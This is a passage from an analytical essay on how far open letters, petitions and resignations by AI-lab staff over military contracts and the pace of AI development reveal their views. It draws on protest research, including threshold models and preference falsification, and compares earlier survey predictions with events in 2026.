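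| Letter and date of count | Signers | Workforce | Share | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | More than 3,000 at Google | About 85,000 | 3.5% | Not reported |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 4 current OpenAI staff | More than 1,000 | Under 0.4% | All 4 |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 28 February 2026 | 573 at Google | Nearly 200,000 | 0.3% | About half of all signers |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 28 February 2026 | 93 at OpenAI | Under 10,000 | At least 0.9% | About half of all signers |
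| Letter against Google's Pentagon contract, May 2026 | About 1,000 at Google | Nearly 200,000 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | 533 at Anthropic | 5,567 | 9.6% | 24% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | 330 at OpenAI | 10,473 | 3.2% | 18% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | 191 at Google | Nearly 200,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

### What a signature reveals

Anthropic had by far the highest participation rate in any of these letters. Signing also carried the least risk there, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed "Pacing the Frontier" and the company endorsed it. Some employees may have signed because their managers had, without having a strong opinion themselves.

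OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and its chief scientist signed it. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as TIME reported.

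Signing a letter against one's own employer is stronger evidence of conviction because the signer risks more. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai objected to a contract that the company wanted and later defended to its staff. In "A Right to Warn", OpenAI employees wrote that some of them feared retaliation. More than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter against their company's AI plans in November 2025, according to Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*.

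The share of signers who stay anonymous is a rough measure of how risky people think a letter is. All the Amazon signers stayed anonymous, as did about half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", but only 24 percent of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day did. On that last letter, 35 percent of Google's signers stayed anonymous, compared with 18 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies thezvi names as endorsing the letter, so Google staff may have been less sure how their employer would react.

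Fear of the employer can't fully explain why people signed anonymously. Some don't want strangers to find their names on a list. Anthropic's signers were more likely to stay anonymous than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Meta's signers had no such endorsement and were about as likely to stay anonymous as OpenAI's, though there were only 62 of them.

Signing a letter also shows agreement only with its text. thezvi praised "Pacing the Frontier" for avoiding the word "pause" and not spelling out the worst dangers, because people with quite different beliefs could then sign it. Seventy of the first-day signers left public comments, which differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a near-term negotiated slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought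 an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one made in a crisis.

The number of signatures therefore does not measure how many people at the labs want to slow down, or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they did not want a pause. A letter demanding an immediate halt would presumably have attracted fewer people, but their signatures would have been better evidence of their beliefs.

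The views of people who don't sign are even harder to infer. To sign, an employee has to hear of the letter, agree with it and decide that signing is worth the trouble. At one hypothetical company, 60 percent of staff agree with a letter, half of those hear about it, and one in ten of those who hear signs, so 3 percent of staff sign. At a second, 20 percent agree, nine in ten of those hear about it, and one in six of those who hear signs, so again 3 percent sign. Agreement is three times as common at the first company, but a reader couldn't tell that from the participation rates.

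Some employees may also think a letter is too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI said that "Pacing the Frontier" played down the danger. One lab employee might have refused to sign because they agreed with him, and another because they thought the danger was imaginary.

Contracts can keep people silent too. Liguori told the BBC that hers barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and other employees said that fear of breaching similar terms stopped them from speaking about AI in warfare. In November, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that Liguori had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

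People usually give up more by resigning than by signing, so a resignation is better evidence that somebody cares, but it isn't always a rejection of the whole industry. The first-day list for "Pacing the Frontier" includes a William Saunders at Anthropic. A "Right to Warn" signer of the same name had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to decide alone. The list also includes Liguori, Kirsch and Jacob Coxon, who all resigned within three months. Liguori left over military contracts and Coxon over extinction risk, a difference their July signatures could not have shown.

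## Whether stated attitudes predict action

In 2019, 74 percent of the ML researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues opposed work on autonomous weapons. About 3.5 percent of Google's staff had signed the petition against Project Maven a year earlier. The researchers could have been sincere despite this gap, since most people who support a cause never do anything for it.

### From sympathy to attendance

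Klandermans and Oegema (1987) surveyed people in the Netherlands about a plan to deploy cruise missiles there. Seventy-four percent opposed the missiles, but only 4 percent went to a large demonstration against them, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements. If all the demonstrators were opponents, about 5 percent of opponents attended.

People could drop out at any of four steps. They had to sympathise with the cause, come into contact with the peace movement, want to attend, and be free of obstacles such as illness or work. Those who wanted to go usually knew others who were going and thought the march would push the government to work against the arms race, even if they didn't believe it would stop the missiles.

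An attitude survey measures only the first of these steps. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 13 percent of the residents who agreed with a local protest group's goals took part in its activities. Among the rest, 26 percent did not know the group existed, 8 percent said nobody had invited them, and only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious.

People who have already decided to act are much more likely to follow through. In a 1994 study that *Micromobilization* also describes, Oegema and Klandermans followed Dutch people who intended to sign a petition against the missiles. Several months later, 18.2 percent had changed their minds and 14.8 percent of the rest had not signed, so about 70 percent did what they had intended. But they were petitioning their government, which is less risky than petitioning an employer.

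### Feelings, intentions and behaviour

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined 182 samples from earlier research to find out which feelings go with protest. They found correlations of between 0.34 and 0.38 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between collective action and each of the three factors they examined: a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can change things by acting together (*efficacy*), and identification with the group.

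The correlations were 0.36 or 0.37 with people's intentions to protest, but between 0.21 and 0.30 with whether they actually protested. Each feeling therefore accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in intentions, but only 4 to 9 percent of the variation in behaviour. Some of this difference may come from the studies' methods, because it was no longer statistically significant once van Zomeren and colleagues adjusted for experiments tending to produce stronger correlations than other studies.

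Anger or resentment about an injustice correlated more strongly with collective action (0.49) than did the judgement that something was unfair (0.34). Most surveys of AI workers ask whether respondents support or oppose a project, which records their judgement but not any anger.

These studies concern people protesting against their own group's disadvantage. An engineer who objects to drone targeting is mostly acting for others, and so may protest for a different purpose. In *The social psychology of protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) wrote that people in a conflict over interests tend to protest to force a change, while people in a conflict over principles more often protest to express their views. This would help explain why the 2026 letter against Google's Pentagon contract apparently gained signatures, from about 600 to about 1,000, even when it had little chance of stopping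 the deal.

Reported action can exceed stated intentions. In Stack Overflow's 2018 survey, 13 percent of developers said they would report unethical code publicly. In Doteveryone's survey of UK tech workers a year later, 29 percent of those who had seen a potentially harmful decision said they had reported it to an outside body. Telling a regulator is less daunting than going public, and people may be more likely to remember a decision if they did something about it. Still, the comparison is a reason not to discount everything workers say they would do by the same amount.

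### Thresholds for joining in

Whether people act also depends on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled each person as having a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone who would act alone has a threshold of 0. Thresholds vary because people face different risks and care to different degrees. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, and an engineer on a work visa is probably in a similar position to an untenured teacher.

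Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding people with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

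The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Participation stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone willing to act at the current turnout has already joined.

This is why two groups with the same average attitude can behave so differently. For example, two teams of ten engineers might be deciding whether to sign a letter, where each engineer's threshold is the number of colleagues who must sign first. In the first team, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. In the second, one engineer has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have a threshold of 5. The average threshold is 4.5 in both teams, but all ten engineers sign in the first and only one signs in the second.

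Granovetter found a similar jump with a more realistic bell-shaped distribution. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation (a measure of the thresholds' spread) is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone riots if it is just above.

A group that is more willing to act can end up doing less than a reluctant one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All are eager to act, but nobody will go first, so nobody acts. Granovetter's first crowd has a far higher average threshold, yet everyone in it riots.

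Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, just over half of them will produce no rioters or only one. Two companies could therefore recruit from the same pool of engineers and treat them identically, yet see a mass protest at one and a single complaint at the other. That difference would not necessarily mean the first company's staff cared more.

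The one-person effect is probably weaker in a real company. Macy and Evtushenko found that if people sometimes act a little before or after their threshold, a single gap in thresholds is less likely to stop a protest, and outcomes become more predictable. The same randomness can start a protest in a group with no natural leader, and its effects increase with the size of the group. These results come from mathematical models, and none of the surveys of AI workers has measured thresholds.

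### Hidden preferences

People may also hide what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. People who fear disapproval or punishment publicly go along with something they privately oppose. Their colleagues see the apparent support, think they are alone in objecting, and keep quiet too. Once enough people speak up, others find it safer to do the same, and opposition that nobody had noticed can grow very quickly. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification among the proposed explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were such surprises.

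If AI workers hide their views in this way, an anonymous survey should find more opposition than their public behaviour suggests, and support for a letter should sometimes grow suddenly. "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter in support of Anthropic's two limits, went from just over 200 signatures to 666 in about a day. That growth is consistent with a cascade of this kind, but also with news of the letter reaching people who were always willing to sign.

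Organisers can make it less frightening to go first by letting people sign anonymously, or by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once, as the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have done. A letter that appears with more than a thousand names already has more than most people need to see before they sign. The number of signatures can therefore change with how organisers run a campaign, even if opinion stays the same.

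People who favour military work may hide their views too, if most of their team opposes it.

### Testing the surveys' predictions

The surveys from 2019 to 2021 suggest that AI workers would protest against weapons and surveillance work rather than logistics, and that more of them would quietly avoid a project than resign over it. They also suggest that far fewer would resign than the 31 percent of researchers who told Zhang and colleagues they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. Only events after the surveys can test these predictions. Maven came before them, and respondents who had read about it may have had it in mind when they answered.

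The prediction about protests over weapons and surveillance was fairly accurate. The main 2026 letters about military work concerned autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and classified uses that nobody outside the military could check. None was about supply chains. But logistics contracts also get less publicity, so some potential opponents may not know about them.

One exception is Hossam Nasr, an engineer on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. After learning that the Israeli military was using Azure during the war in Gaza, he helped start a protest group, No Azure for Apartheid, and organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus in October 2024. He says the company fired him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. As a technology, cloud storage is closer to logistics than to weapons, but Nasr objected to how a particular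 army was using it. The surveys had asked about respondents' own countries or the United States.

The largest protest at Google was over sexual harassment and misconduct rather than military work. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out, more than six times as many as the 3,000 who had signed the Maven letter. A survey about military projects could not have predicted the walkout. People may be more willing to protest how their employer treats them and their colleagues than what a customer does with their work.

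**Avoidance and resignation.** The table compares what researchers told Zhang and colleagues they would do about autonomous weapons with what Google's staff did in two disputes. The 2018 shares are of Google's whole workforce. The 2026 shares are of the roughly 10,000 people at Google DeepMind, assuming everyone who signed the letter worked there.

| Action | Researchers who said they would | Maven, 2018 | Pentagon contract, 2026 |
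|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the project | 55% | No count | No count |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 3.5% | 10% at most |
| Resign | 31%, including threats to resign | 0.01% | 0.03%, public cases only |

Outsiders can't count the workers who quietly ask for a different project, so they can't confirm that avoidance is more common than resignation. The best evidence comes from workers' own accounts. In Doteveryone's survey, people who had seen a harmful decision were far more likely to have raised it with colleagues or a manager than to have left. Some of CSET's respondents said worries about DoD had influenced which projects they took.

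The prediction that far fewer than 31 percent would resign was correct but very easy to meet. It would have held even if a tenth of Google's staff had left, which would have been extraordinary.

The small turnout for the 2018 Google petition is compatible with strong opposition among the people who build AI. If a quarter of Google's staff had views like those of the ML researchers, nobody else would sign, and half of that quarter heard about the petition, then 12.5 percent of staff would have been potential signers. If 45 percent of them intended to sign and 70 percent of those followed through, as in the Dutch study, turnout would have been 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.7, or 3.9 percent, which is close to the actual figure. The share of staff with those views and the share of them who heard about the petition are guesses.

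The share of researchers who said they would resign or threaten to is about 2,000 times the share of Google's staff who left over Project Maven, and no reasonable estimate of how many employees had heard of the project would explain that difference. Some respondents must have meant only that they would threaten to resign, and others probably overestimated how much they would be willing to give up.

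Surveys are a weak test of whether stated attitudes predict action, because none recorded workers' views on a specific contract before those same workers had to decide how to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed mostly academics in 2019, and CSET asked company staff about hypothetical contracts in 2020. Google's staff faced real contracts, for drone footage analysis in 2018 and for general-purpose models in 2026. When a prediction fails, there is no way to tell whether people acted against their stated views or whether the survey covered different people and a different choice.

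### Belfield's forecast and what happened in 2026

In early 2020, Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* examined whether people in AI would keep the influence they had shown over Maven. Belfield counted academics, students and campaigners as part of this community, as well as company staff. The community had another success in 2018, when 50 researchers announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over a research centre's links to an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

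Belfield attributed these successes to a shared culture and to strong demand for scarce skills. Workers have bargaining power when their refusal would hurt their employer and they can withstand a dispute themselves. In 2020 AI companies could not easily replace their specialists, who could find well-paid jobs elsewhere. Large technology companies also depended on consumers, who might side with the protesters. But few tech workers belonged to unions, and many had signed confidentiality agreements.

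Belfield thought most of the favourable conditions would probably last, but called the community's prospects "uncertain". Universities were training more specialists, which would weaken the bargaining position of existing staff unless demand grew as fast. Members of a larger workforce might also have less in common than those of one in which everyone had attended the same small conferences.

Google's response in 2026 suggests that staff had lost much of their leverage. Nolan reported that the company told employees it "proudly" worked with the US military and would keep doing so. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee, thought companies hoped AI might replace some of their engineers, and a DeepMind researcher said job cuts from automation had made it harder to push back.

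Conditions outside Google had also changed. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so an engineer who left Google in protest had fewer places to go. Refusing had also become riskier for management. In 2018 Google gave up a contract, but in 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Even staff as angry and as hard to replace as in 2018 would have had to threaten Google with a much larger loss to get the same result.

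OpenAI made some concessions after its Pentagon deal angered employees and led customers to boycott ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. This fits Belfield's point about consumers, though it's hard to tell how much employees contributed to the outcome. Google faced less public scrutiny over its own deal and did not back down.

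Belfield was therefore right about what workers' influence depends on and right to be cautious about whether it would last. People are less likely to join a protest they expect to fail, so Google's firmness could have reduced turnout without making its staff more accepting of military work.

### What would predict activism better

A survey designed to forecast protest would include questions about the steps between opinion and action. The first step is knowing what one's employer has agreed to, since workers can't protest a contract they haven't heard of. In CSET's survey, only 17 percent of AI professionals always knew who funded their projects.

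Researchers could measure thresholds directly by asking people whether they would sign a letter if no colleagues had signed, if 10 had, or if 500 had. The answers would show how many people are willing to go first and whether a gap in the thresholds would stop others from following. They would still be stated intentions, but they would be more useful than an average level of support.

Asking respondents what they think their colleagues will do would also help. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, describes such expectations as self-fulfilling, because people who expect a low turnout stay away and help cause it. If most engineers at a company privately object to a contract but believe that few others do, a credible report of the survey's results could set off a protest.

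Personal connections matter because organisers tend to recruit people they know. In Granovetter's model, someone may also count a friend's decision twice as heavily as a stranger's. A person who joins only once half the crowd has joined would not act if 48 of 100 people had, but would if they had 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them were among the 48. An engineer is therefore more likely to sign if close teammates have signed than if they only see a large total on a website. Google made it harder for staff to see what colleagues elsewhere in the company were doing when it closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

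Past behaviour is another good guide to who will act. About 90 percent of the volunteers in Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, had already been active in a movement or civic organisation. At an AI company, the number of people who have signed or organised an earlier letter may predict the next protest better than the percentage who disapprove of military work.

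All of this would help predict how many people take part, but not whether they succeed. Predicting success also requires knowing what management could lose by giving in, which no survey of employees can measure.
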